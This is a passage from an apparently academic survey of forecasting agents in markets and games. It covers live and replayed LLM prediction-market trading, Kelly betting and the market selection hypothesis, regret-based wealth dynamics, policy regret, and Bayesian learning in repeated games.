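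In Ding and colleagues' figures, Grok made 33 per cent on its five bets against the favourite, although they write that betting against the market was unprofitable for every model. They also write that the more often a model bet against the market, the worse its results, but ChatGPT made such bets more often than Gemini and had a higher return.

Chance could account for much of the spread in returns. If Claude and Grok had each staked the same amount on every bet, their hit rates and returns would imply 95 per cent margins of error of about 27 and 15 percentage points respectively, so neither return is clearly different from zero. Favourites also did unusually well in this tournament. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have made a profit of $1,041, or 10 per cent, without any forecasting skill.

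### Trading with real money

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in a fixed list of 29 market series. All six lost money, between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent, with an average loss of 22.6 per cent. From 9 February they also traded on Polymarket, where they lost an average of 1.1 per cent.

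Zhang and colleagues present profit as a strict test of forecasting, because a trader must be right where the crowd is wrong. But they rank the models by account value and record no proper score, so a loss could come from bad forecasts, bad bets or the cost of frequent trading. Comparing the exchanges doesn't separate these causes either, because on Polymarket the models could choose any market on the exchange, had different tools and traded for half as long. The six losses also aren't independent evidence, since the models traded the same Kalshi series over the same weeks.

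Gu and colleagues ran a much smaller live test of their matched bet. Gemini 3 Pro, with access to Google Search, started with $200 on Kalshi and traded for 26 days in April and May 2026. Every two hours it looked for markets due to close in 2 to 14 days, made forecasts and adjusted its holdings. It avoided trading in the last three hours before an event and on questions about whether somebody would mention a particular word or topic, which language models forecast badly. The account grew to $360.67 after $26.31 in fees.

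The return was 80.3 per cent, but Gu and colleagues emphasise a trimmed figure of 24.2 per cent, which leaves out the three best and three worst trades. Trimming is a sensible precaution. If both percentages refer to the original $200, those six trades together supplied about $112 of the $161 profit.

In one market, Kalshi traders put the chance that the US president would sign an executive order in a certain week at 66 per cent. Gemini lowered its forecast to 31 per cent after finding that an order in the news had been signed the day before the week began. It bought "no" contracts at 37 cents and eventually made $19.23. Another trade that Gu and colleagues describe made $45.65 because Gemini worked out when the government would measure its oil reserve. That trade took place in late March, before the stated period of the test.

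The pilot shows that matched betting can make money despite real spreads, fees and unfilled orders. It had no second account using the same forecasts with equal stakes, so it can't show that the betting rule produced the profit. Twenty-six days and 129 markets are too few to estimate a long-run return. One co-author works at Kalshi Research, and an exchange benefits when people believe they can profit by trading on it. Gu and colleagues say they did not set out to establish a reliable trading advantage.

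### Telling the explanations apart

Trading costs are the simplest explanation for the losses. According to Wang and colleagues, most models lost money under realistic execution in PolyBench, a 2026 benchmark that uses snapshots of order books. Gu and colleagues cite Joshua Della Vedova's 2026 paper on who profits from prediction markets, which is subtitled "execution, not information". But costs alone cannot explain why different betting rules had such different returns on the same forecasts and prices. A researcher could measure the effect of costs by recalculating each return at the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, without fees. Any remaining loss would have to come from the forecasts or the choice of bets.

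The evidence for poor bet sizing is stronger, because both replays held the forecasts fixed and changed the stakes. They also show that no sizing rule suits every forecaster. Only *The Losing Winner* tests the effect of the training objective. An extension could train separate copies of one model on correct labels, a proper score and trading profit, then give every copy the same betting rule.

Adverse selection is much harder to detect in a replay, which assumes that the learner could have traded at the archived price and that nobody would have cancelled an offer or changed a price in response. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a contract that paid out if Dallas got no more than two inches of rain in January cost 5 cents, although weather reports made more rain than that unlikely. The prices were also inconsistent, since they implied that more than three inches was more likely than more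 than two. In the replay, the learner earns a return of 1,900 per cent. A real trader might have found only a few contracts at that price, or none.

The losses on large disagreements in the replays therefore can't come from sellers reacting to the learner. The learner selects those bets itself, and it tends to disagree most with the price where its own errors are largest. Better-informed traders may make this worse in live markets. Yang and colleagues found that some models forecast better than the price well before an event, but that prices reflected late news faster and were more accurate than the models near the end. A learner that updates slowly would then have its orders filled mainly when its forecast was out of date.

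Ruling out chance takes many more bets than most of these studies had. A one-dollar bet at even odds has a standard deviation of about one dollar, so distinguishing a 5 per cent return from zero takes roughly 1,500 independent bets. Bets in hundreds of markets on the same few events would not count as hundreds of independent bets. Researchers also need to choose the model, the betting rule and the treatment of outliers before they see the results.

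A live trial could separate most of the explanations. One model would forecast every eligible market, and researchers would randomly assign each market to a betting rule or to no order. Comparing the rules would measure the effect of bet size. Comparing the outcomes of filled and unfilled orders would show whether other traders left the model with the worse bets, which could matter a great deal because 160 of 396 orders in the Kalshi pilot did not fill. Comparing markets with and without orders would show how much the model's own trades moved prices.

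## Which learners keep their money when they bet against each other

The AI traders in these trials mostly took prices that others had set. If learners bet mainly against each other, their own bets set the price, and one learner's gain is another's loss. Many economists have argued that accurate traders end up with the money in such a market, an idea called the market selection hypothesis. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, trace it to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman, who argued in the early 1950s that competition removes unprofitable firms. In the 1960s, Paul Cootner and Eugene Fama applied the idea to investors. Cootner reasoned that a group with better forecasts would grow richer, and that its growing wealth would pull prices towards true values.

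Alchian added that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is slow.

### Wealth as a Bayesian posterior

Suppose two traders, Cara and Dan, have $50 each and bet on the same kind of event in every round. Cara always believes the event's chance is 0.6, which is correct, and Dan always believes it is 0.5. Both use Kelly betting, so Cara puts $30 on the event and $20 against it, while Dan puts $25 on each side. The winning side collects the whole $100, so if each winning contract pays $1, there must be 100 contracts on each side. The $55 bet on the event therefore buys 100 contracts at 55 cents each. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove more generally that the price among Kelly bettors is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth.

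If the event happens, Cara has $54.55 and Dan has $45.45, and the next price is 0.555. If it doesn't, Cara has $44.44 and Dan has $55.56, and the next price is 0.544. A Bayesian mixture that started with equal weights on 0.6 and 0.5 would make the same forecasts, and its weights would match the traders' shares of the money. The market updates by Bayes' rule even though neither trader changes their own forecast.

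Each round multiplies the ratio of Cara's wealth to Dan's by 1.2 or 0.8. The logarithm of the ratio grows by 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.020 per round on average, so a typical ratio after 100 rounds is about 7.5. At that ratio, Cara has $88 and the price is 0.588. Cara still has about an 18 per cent chance of being behind after 100 rounds, but after 1,000 rounds that chance is below one in a thousand.

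Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 such traders with fixed beliefs spread between 0 and 1. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and the richest traders were then those who believed its probability was about 2/3. With enough traders spread evenly over all possible beliefs, the price follows Laplace's rule, which gives 11/17, or 0.647, after those rounds.

The price also has a regret guarantee, meaning that whatever the outcomes, its total log score trails any trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. This follows from the wealth identity, because no trader can own more than all the money. With 100 equally rich traders, the limit is ln(100), or about 4.6.

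This guarantee compares the price only with individual traders. Suppose the true chance is 0.56. The opening price of 0.55 is almost right, but Cara's belief of 0.6 has a smaller expected log-score error than Dan's (0.0033 against 0.0072), so Cara ends up with nearly all the money and the price moves to 0.6, further from the truth. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that the price in such a market converges to the belief closest to the truth, even if that belief is wrong.

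### Saving, risk and missing markets

Cara and Dan reinvest everything, but most traders also spend money. *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) describes earlier work by Blume and Easley on traders who all follow the same saving rule. If some of these traders maximise expected log wealth using correct beliefs, they eventually hold all the wealth. Otherwise, the richest traders may not be the most accurate.

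A high expected return does not ensure that a trader survives. Suppose a Kelly bettor who puts the probability of an event at 0.55 holds nearly all the wealth, so the price is about 0.55. A newcomer correctly puts the probability at 0.6 but stakes three times the Kelly amount, the same bet a Kelly bettor would make with a forecast of 0.7. The newcomer's average return is 3 per cent per round, compared with 1 per cent at the Kelly stake. But its typical wealth shrinks by 1.7 per cent per round, so the less accurate trader keeps nearly all the wealth.

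Sandroni reached a more favourable result by letting traders choose how much to save. Each trader has a discount factor, the weight it gives to spending one period later compared with spending now. If all traders have the same discount factor, those with accurate predictions prosper most and the others are driven out of the market. A trader with the newcomer's appetite for risk would also save more when it expected good returns, and this would more than make up for its oversized bets.

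In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) extended the result to any Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Complete markets, where traders can buy a contract on every possible outcome, produce such allocations. In these allocations, only traders' discount factors and beliefs determine who survives.

Attitudes to risk don't determine who keeps their money, because of how efficient trade divides consumption. After any history of outcomes, each trader places some value on a little extra consumption. With equal discount factors, the ratio of Dan's value to Cara's is a constant times the probability Cara gave that history, divided by the probability Dan gave it. This ratio grows without limit as evidence for Cara's belief accumulates. If total consumption is bounded, that can happen only if Dan's consumption falls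 towards zero. His attitude to risk affects only how fast it falls.

Patience can outweigh accuracy. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index:

logarithm of the discount factor − error of the belief,

where the error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes. Suppose Cara has a discount factor of 0.96 and Dan has one of 0.99. With logarithmic utility, they spend 4 per cent and 1 per cent of their wealth per round. Cara's index is −0.041 and Dan's is −0.010 − 0.020 = −0.030, so Dan takes over and the price settles at the wrong value of 0.5. His mistake costs him only about as much as spending an extra 2 per cent of his wealth each round.

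In incomplete markets, an inaccurate trader can win even against an accurate one with the same discount factor. Suppose the only asset is a share in a farm, and nobody can bet on the harvest. Cara and Dan then earn the same return on their savings. If Dan is too pessimistic about future harvests, he might save 97 per cent of his wealth each year while Cara saves 95 per cent. After 100 years, Dan's wealth has grown about eight times as much as hers. In a complete market, Cara could have profited from his error by selling him overpriced insurance against bad harvests. In a 2002 draft of their paper, Blume and Easley show that either optimism or pessimism can make an inaccurate trader save enough to win, depending on the trader's preferences.

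The hypothesis also needs revising if accurate forecasts cost money. Blume and Easley describe a 2005 model by Emanuela Sciubba in which informed traders pay for their information and uninformed traders do not vanish.

### Survival, dominance and profit

A trader survives if its share of total wealth stays above some positive level in the long run, vanishes if its share falls to zero, and dominates if its share approaches one. These terms describe a trader's share of wealth, which is different from its profit.

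When both traders reinvest everything, Cara ends up with almost all the money, but she can never win more than Dan's $50. An accurate learner earns the most while other people's mistakes still affect the price, so her bets and profits shrink as the price approaches 0.6. If the price stayed fixed at 0.5, the same forecasts would typically turn $50 into about $375 in 100 rounds.

A trader that always adopts the current price as its forecast never bets, so it keeps its money even if it knows nothing. Its forecasts may still be good. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online contest in which the simple average of all forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of the participants.

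### How regret determines wealth

Cara and Dan never learn, but *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) studies traders who use different learning methods. In the model, one of several outcomes occurs each round with fixed probabilities, independently of earlier rounds. Traders divide all their wealth among contracts on the outcomes. The price of each contract is the average share of wealth that traders put on it, weighted by each trader's wealth. Every trader wants their own wealth to grow as fast as possible.

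Regret here is measured in log score against the best constant division of wealth. All traders share this benchmark, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

ln(A's wealth / B's wealth) = B's regret − A's regret + ln(their starting ratio).

The formula holds after any number of rounds. A trader therefore survives only if its regret never exceeds a competitor's by more than some fixed amount.

A learner can fail to survive even if its average regret per round tends to zero. Computer scientists call such learners "no-regret" and usually consider them successful. Suppose one learner's regret is ln T after T rounds and another's is 2 ln T. Both averages tend to zero, but after 10,000 rounds, the first learner's wealth has grown 10,000 times as much as the second's.

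Even a trader who knows the true probabilities has some regret, because the benchmark is fitted to the outcomes that happened to occur. With two outcomes, this regret averages about one half and does not keep growing. A Bayesian mixture whose hypotheses include the truth does almost as well, because it trails the informed trader by no more than a fixed amount. Easley and colleagues conclude that an exact Bayesian with a finite list of hypotheses containing the truth survives against any competitor who cannot see the future. Such a Bayesian also drives out every learner whose regret keeps growing.

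Laplace's rule is one such learner. Its regret is at most ln(T + 1) on any sequence of two outcomes, and about ½ ln T when the chance is constant. The table shows what happens if it bets against two Bayesians when the true chance is 0.6 and all three start with equal wealth. The exact Bayesian starts with equal weights on the hypotheses 0.5 and 0.6, and the near-miss Bayesian starts with equal weights on 0.5 and 0.62. The shares are typical values calculated from average log scores.

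| Rounds | Exact Bayesian | Near-miss Bayesian | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 96% | 0.02% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 99% | about 0 | 1% |

The exact Bayesian wins because it starts with more information, namely a short list of probabilities that happens to include the true one. Laplace's rule is also Bayesian, but its prior spreads belief evenly over every probability from 0 to 1. Easley and colleagues point out that some no-regret algorithms are equivalent to Bayesian learning with a prior of this kind.

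Two exact Bayesians with finite lists of hypotheses can both keep some of their money. In one simulation, the first learner considered three hypotheses and the second considered the same three plus one more. Each learner weighted its hypotheses equally, so the true one started with a weight of 1/3 for the first learner and 1/4 for the second. The ratio of their wealth tends to the ratio of these weights, 4/3, so the first typically ends up with 57 per cent of the money and the second with 43 per cent.

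Lengthening a learner's list of candidate hypotheses adds a fixed amount to its regret, but giving it another unknown quantity to estimate adds an amount that grows with the number of rounds. Blume and Easley show that markets select among Bayesians by the size of their parameter space. Suppose one learner estimates a single probability for all rounds, and another estimates separate probabilities for odd and even rounds. If the distinction is unnecessary, the second learner has about ½ ln T more regret after T rounds. After 10,000 rounds, it has roughly 1/100 of the first learner's wealth.

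### Small errors in a Bayesian learner

The near-miss Bayesian becomes almost certain of 0.62 and then loses 0.00084 in log wealth per round relative to the truth. Its total loss therefore grows in proportion to T, while the regret of Laplace's rule grows only with ln T. If these two bet without the exact Bayesian, the near-miss Bayesian typically has 77 per cent of the money after 1,000 rounds. Laplace's rule catches up after about 3,100 rounds, and the near-miss Bayesian has only about half a per cent of the money after 10,000. Easley and colleagues prove that any no-regret learner eventually drives out a Bayesian whose list omits the truth, however small the error.

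The size of the error affects how long Laplace's rule takes to catch up, which would be about 16,500 rounds if the hypothesis were 0.61 instead of 0.62. In a market that closes after 1,000 rounds, the slightly wrong Bayesian is the better choice.

A Bayesian can't fix the error by keeping its forecast between two hypotheses. If its list contains 0.5 and 0.62, some mixture of them equals 0.6 exactly, but Bayes' rule moves the weights past that mixture because it keeps shifting weight toward the best single hypothesis.

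Easley and colleagues also simulated a Bayesian learner whose best option was only slightly wrong. The true chance was 0.7, and the Bayesian could choose among 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3. Its competitor used UCB, an algorithm that tries several options and increasingly favours the ones that pay best. The Bayesian held at least half the wealth for about half of the first 10,000 rounds, but later lost nearly all of it. However, the competitor's options included 0.7, so the learners differed in information as well as method. When both had the same list of options and it included the true chance, the Bayesian won.

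Errors in updating can also ruin a Bayesian with the right list. Suppose that in each round the learner tosses a coin and either gives the new evidence 10 per cent too much weight and its earlier beliefs 10 per cent too little, or the reverse. Although the errors average zero, one round of each kind multiplies the effect of old evidence by 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99, so this effect typically halves about every 140 rounds and the learner's forecasts never settle. Easley and colleagues prove that its regret grows in proportion to T for any error size.

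This result matters less in practice when the errors are very small. With errors of 1 per cent, old evidence takes about 14,000 rounds to lose half its effect. If the hypotheses are 0.5 and 0.6, the odds in favour of the truth will usually be enormous by then. The remaining weight on the wrong hypothesis would cost the learner almost nothing per round, so it could keep most of its money for longer than any real market lasts.

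### Combining the two methods

Exact Bayesians are also slow to adapt if the true chance changes. Suppose it is 0.6 for 10,000 rounds and then becomes 0.5. A Bayesian with both hypotheses has odds of about e²⁰¹ in favour of 0.6 at the time of the change, and needs roughly another 9,900 rounds to reverse them. Easley and colleagues propose adding 1/t² to every hypothesis's weight after round t, then rescaling the weights to sum to one. This keeps the weight on 0.5 from falling much below one in a hundred million by round 10,000, so the learner recovers in about 900 rounds. If the chance never changes, the learner's regret remains bounded with high probability.

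That helps only if the Bayesian's list includes the new chance. If the list may omit the true chance, one proposal is to run a no-regret learner alongside the Bayesian and switch to it permanently once the Bayesian's total log score has fallen far enough behind. The threshold grows slightly faster than √t, so bad luck is unlikely to trigger a switch when the list does include the true chance.

This keeps the average regret per round close to zero in the long run, but wealth depends on the total regret. The near-miss Bayesian falls behind so slowly that it would take more than 100 million rounds to reach the threshold, and by then it would have lost practically all its money to Laplace's rule. A lower threshold would save more of its money, but a learner with the right list would also switch by mistake more often.

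### Which competitors, and for how long

An exact Bayesian is guaranteed to be optimal only if the true model is among its hypotheses. A no-regret learner has a weaker guarantee that holds for every sequence, but no learner can keep its regret below a fixed limit on all sequences. The slow growth in regret that drives Laplace's rule out of the market is therefore unavoidable for a learner that assumes so little.

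Solomonoff induction seems to avoid this choice because its list contains every computable hypothesis. If some program gives the true chances, a Solomonoff learner survives even against a trader who knows them. But if that program is 100 bits long and the two start with equal wealth, the learner is guaranteed only about 10⁻³⁰ of their combined wealth.

Survival also matters less if the stakes do not grow with wealth. Easley and colleagues note that payoffs in auctions and online retail often add up from round to round. A slower learner can then keep earning money, though a faster one earns more.

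Their theorems also assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price. This is a reasonable approximation when each trader holds little of the wealth, but it is much less plausible once one learner holds 96 per cent, since that learner could gain by taking into account how its bets affect the price and how other traders react.

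## Opponents that adapt to the learner

When other agents react to a learner's moves, the learner needs to know what would happen if it followed a different strategy, as well as what will probably happen next. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a learner can forecast every event correctly and still be badly wrong about what would happen under a different strategy.

In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 points and the other player gets nothing. Suppose the learner's opponent plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the learner's previous move.

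A learner that knows this rule predicts each of the opponent's moves with certainty. If it chooses the best immediate reply, it always defects, because defecting earns 5 rather than 3 when the opponent cooperates and 1 rather than 0 when the opponent defects. It gets 5 points in the first round and 1 point in each later round, while a learner that always cooperates gets 3 points in every round.

| Strategy over 100 rounds | Points | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
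|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 200 | 0 |

Ordinary regret keeps the opponent's moves fixed. The defector faced one cooperative move and 99 defections, and steady cooperation against those moves would have earned only 3 points, so the defector has no regret. The cooperator faced 100 cooperative moves, and defecting against all of them would have earned 500 points, so its regret is 200. By this measure, the defector did better than the cooperator, even though it earned only a third as many points.

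Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, defined policy regret to correct this. In their model, the payoff in each round can depend on all the learner's earlier moves. If y is the best fixed action to compare with, then

ordinary regret = total from playing y after the learner's actual history − actual total,

policy regret = total from playing y after a history of only y − actual total.

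Ordinary regret compares the learner's result with what it would have got by secretly playing other moves while the opponent reacted to its original ones. Arora and colleagues call this comparison peculiar. A learner could even reduce its ordinary regret on purpose by repeating a move that makes the opponent punish every option equally. The two measures agree if the opponent ignores what the learner does.

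*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether a learner with no policy regret must also have no ordinary regret. The cooperator in the table is a counterexample, since it has ordinary regret but no policy regret.

### Keeping policy regret low

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that bases all later losses on the learner's first action. A learner with two possible actions must start with one of them at least half the time. If it starts with that action, it loses 1 point in every later round. Otherwise, it loses nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner loses at least about 500 points on average, while a player who always used the other action would lose none. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because nothing it does after the first round changes its losses.

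An opponent can also do this to a particular algorithm by copying its calculations. EXP3 is a standard method for learners that see only the payoffs of the actions they take. If the opponent sets the loss for each action equal to the probability that EXP3 currently gives it, EXP3 drifts towards choosing all actions equally often. With two actions, it then loses half a point per round, although a learner that repeated either action would lose almost nothing per round in the long run.

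The learner can do better if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. It can group the rounds into batches longer than m, repeat one action throughout each batch, and give a standard algorithm only the batch's average result. Actions from earlier batches then affect at most the first m rounds of each batch.

Against tit-for-tat, a batch of ten cooperative moves earns 30 points if the learner has just cooperated and 27 if it has just defected. A batch of ten defections earns 14 and 10 points, respectively. Cooperation is now better in both cases, so an algorithm that would have learned to defect learns to cooperate. Batching also slows learning. If the original algorithm's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, Arora and colleagues' bound on the batched version's policy regret grows with T^(2/3).

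Batching fails against an opponent who defects forever after the learner defects once. The learner has to try defecting to find out the consequences, and by then it cannot reverse them.

### What accurate prediction can secure

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players can learn to predict each other if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. This follows from the regret bound for Bayesian mixtures, because the true strategy is one of the player's hypotheses. If every player also chooses a best reply to their beliefs, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

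Such an equilibrium may be poor. Suppose the opponent plays suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. The learner thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the opponent plays this strategy and a 99 per cent chance that it always defects. The learner also values each round at 90 per cent of the one before.

Cooperating once would show the learner which hypothesis is right, but it would lose a point by doing so. The discovery is worth about 17 points if the opponent is copying, but the learner gives that only about a 1% chance, so the expected value is 0.17 points. The learner therefore always defects. Its two hypotheses then make the same forecast in every round, so the evidence never changes their weights. The learner's prior includes the true hypothesis, its forecasts are perfect and it chooses a best reply to its beliefs, yet it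 earns 1 point per round when it could have earned 3.

Foster and Vohra showed in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (1997) that if two players make calibrated forecasts of each other's moves and choose the best immediate reply to those forecasts, their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, which is broader than the set of Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator could privately recommend a move to each player, as a traffic light does for two drivers at a crossing, and neither would gain by disobeying if the other obeyed.

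In the prisoner's dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is for both players to defect, so two calibrated learners of this kind end up with 1 point each. Other games have several correlated equilibria. Suppose two players each get 2 points if both choose Left, 1 point if both choose Right, and nothing otherwise. Both players always choosing Right is a correlated equilibrium, and Foster and Vohra show that for every correlated equilibrium, some calibrated learning rule leads to it. Calibration therefore does not ensure that the players settle on Left, where both would score more.

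### Cautious beliefs and best replies

The grain of truth condition is hard to meet. No player can learn to predict every possible opponent, just as no predictor can learn every sequence of bits, so a player has to concentrate on a limited set of strategies. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (1997) asked whether such a set could be broad enough to count as cautious and still contain the strategies the players choose.

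Nachbar calls the strategies in this set conventional and sets two conditions. First, if both players use conventional strategies, each must learn to predict how play will continue. Second, each player must have a conventional strategy that is a best reply to their beliefs. If both conditions hold, players who choose conventional strategies over equally good alternatives will learn to predict each other and approach a Nash equilibrium.

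To avoid assuming the equilibrium in advance, he also requires the set to be neutral:

- It does not depend on the payoffs.
- It treats the players alike, and treats their available actions alike.
- If it contains a strategy, it contains trivial variants, such as one that plays heads wherever the original plays tails.
- Giving a player more actions does not shrink the set.
- For each strategy that randomises, it contains one that makes a definite choice among the same moves.

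Any standard limit on complexity, such as a limit on memory, gives a neutral set. Nachbar proved that in repeated games where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, no beliefs can meet both demands with a neutral set if the players are impatient enough. In some games, including matching pennies, this holds however patient the players are.

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins a dollar from Bob if the coins match and pays him a dollar if they don't. Suppose Ann has a conventional strategy with no randomising. By neutrality, Bob's set contains the strategy of working out her next move and showing the opposite side. If he used it, Ann would have to learn to predict him. She would then expect to lose every round, although tossing a coin would let her break even. Her strategy is therefore not a best reply to her beliefs.

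She can't get a best reply by randomising among conventional strategies. A randomised strategy is a best reply only if every definite strategy it might produce is also a best reply, and no conventional strategy is.

Suppose Ann and Bob each believe that the other always shows heads, always shows tails or tosses a fair coin every round. A best reply is to watch the other player's first move and assume they will keep repeating it. This strategy is not one of the three, so neither player considered it possible that the other would use it.

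If both open with heads, Ann wins the first round. She expects Bob to show heads again, so she keeps showing heads. Bob also expects more heads from her, so he switches to tails for good. Ann has now seen him show both sides, which leaves only the third hypothesis. From then on she forecasts a 50 per cent chance of heads, which gives her no reason to change her own move. She loses a dollar in every later round, while Bob predicts all her moves correctly. Whatever the opening moves, the winner of the first round loses every later round.

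Adding more complicated strategies to the set also makes the best replies more complicated, so the set still doesn't include them. A set of all strategies would include them, but then the players could no longer learn to predict each other.

Nachbar claims that failure is possible, not that it is likely, and he later generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (2003). Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects that the first demand is stronger than necessary, because to reach equilibrium players need to be able to learn only optimal play, not any conventional play that might occur. Norman shows that this weaker requirement can hold in many of the games that Nachbar's theorem covers, including coordination games. Players in those games can benefit from being predictable, whereas in matching pennies each player has a reason to avoid doing what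 the other predicts.

### Payoffs that only their owner knows

Nachbar's theorem restricts what players may believe. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) removes this restriction but adds uncertainty about payoffs. In its example, the prizes in a game of matching pennies include an ice cream and a milk shake, and neither player knows how much the other likes them.

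The formal result concerns two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss and both players randomise over all their actions in every equilibrium. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each payoff before play begins. Each player sees only their own payoffs, knows the distribution of the other's, and learns only from the moves. Both maximise their expected payoffs exactly, and they value later rounds less than earlier ones, though the difference can be arbitrarily small. If the random amounts are small enough, with probability 1 at least one player never learns to predict the other, whatever their priors and learning rules. That player's forecasts are substantially wrong in a positive fraction of rounds.

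In the simplest case, Ann and Bob both forecast well and care only about the current round. If Ann were certain to show heads, Bob would predict this and show tails. Ann would predict that and show tails too, which contradicts the assumption that she was certain to show heads. At least one of them must therefore be randomising, and the other must know it.

But a player who exactly maximises her expected payoff will randomise only if both actions have equal expected payoffs. Suppose Ann wins $1 if she and Bob both show heads, wins $1.02 if they both show tails, and loses $1 otherwise. She is indifferent only if she thinks Bob's chance of showing heads is 101/201, or about 0.5025. If she thinks it is 0.502, she will always show tails, and if she thinks it is 0.503, she will always show heads.

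Her forecast depends on the moves so far, and there are only countably many possible sequences of moves. Her payoffs come from a continuous range, so the probability that any of these forecasts makes her exactly indifferent between moves is zero. She therefore never randomises, and neither does Bob.

The argument is longer for patient players, because they might settle into a predictable pattern of rewards and punishments. Foster and Young show that good forecasts would still require both players to randomise for many rounds in a row. Each player would then have to be indifferent between repeating one action throughout those rounds and repeating the other, which again has probability zero.

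The result depends heavily on exact maximisation. If Ann and Bob both tossed fair coins and knew it, their forecasts would be perfect. With the payoffs above, Ann would lose only half a cent per round by tossing a coin instead of always showing tails. Players who accept such small losses can be predictable, because a good forecast only has to give the right probability, not the actual move.

### A set that contains its own best replies

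Nachbar's difficulty is that the players' best replies keep falling outside the set of strategies they consider. Two players who use Solomonoff induction have the same problem, because each considers only computable opponents and neither player is computable. They also could not simulate each other, because neither simulation would finish.

*Reflective Oracles* (2015) introduces an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each question is whether a program's chance of returning 1 is above some number p. For programs that always finish, the oracle answers yes if the chance is above p and no if it is below p. If the chance equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

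The oracle's random answers avoid a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether its own chance of returning 1 is above one half, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly when the chance is exactly one half. The same kind of balance produces the equilibrium of matching pennies.

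Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used the oracle in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their set contains the strategies that a program with access to the oracle can carry out. A Bayesian player gives every strategy in this set positive probability and uses the oracle to find a best reply, so the best reply is also in the set. When several such players face each other, each therefore gives the others' strategies positive probability.

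This is consistent with Foster and Young's theorem. In their theorem, payoffs come from a continuous range, and no prior can give every value in that range a positive probability. A prior can do this for programs because they are countable.

The solution has two main drawbacks. The first is that no computer can run it exactly. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to players with more than two actions. It concerns strategies that a program can approach through a series of guesses, without knowing when the guesses have become correct. The second drawback is that the players must share the same oracle, and this can partly coordinate their choices in advance. If two players want to choose the same side and each queries the oracle about the other's choice, "both Left" and "both Right" are both consistent answers,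 so the choice of oracle determines which one happens before play begins.

### Exploiting a learner that has no regret

An opponent who knows how a learner works can plan ahead and steer it. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how much such an opponent, the optimiser, can gain. They compared the optimiser's average payoff with the Stackelberg value, the most it could get in a single round by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly randomised, and letting the learner choose a best reply.

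Deng and colleagues show that the optimiser can get nearly the Stackelberg value per round against any learner whose average regret tends to zero, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated by the others. The optimiser can sometimes get much more from a mean-based learner, which nearly always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The multiplicative weights method, which randomises to protect a learner from hostile sequences, is mean-based.

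The proof uses a small game. In each cell below, the optimiser's payoff comes first and the learner's second. The 0.1 stands for a bonus that the optimiser can make as small as it likes if the game is long enough.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser does best when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if the optimiser commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the optimiser loses 2 points. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it cannot average more than 0 against any column. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

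Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The optimiser plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| Rounds | Optimiser | Learner | Optimiser's points | Learner's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 900 | 0 |

During the first half, the total for Mid falls to −500. Mid is the best reply throughout the second half, but its total takes all 500 rounds to return to zero. The learner therefore plays Right, and the optimiser averages 0.9 points per round. The informed bettor who bluffed the Bayesian bookmaker used a similar plan.

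The learner finishes with 0 points and no regret, because always playing Right or always Mid would also have earned 0. However, it would have earned 450 more points by playing Mid each time it played Right. Swap regret measures this kind of loss by comparing the learner's score with what it would have earned under every rule that replaces one action with another wherever the learner used it.

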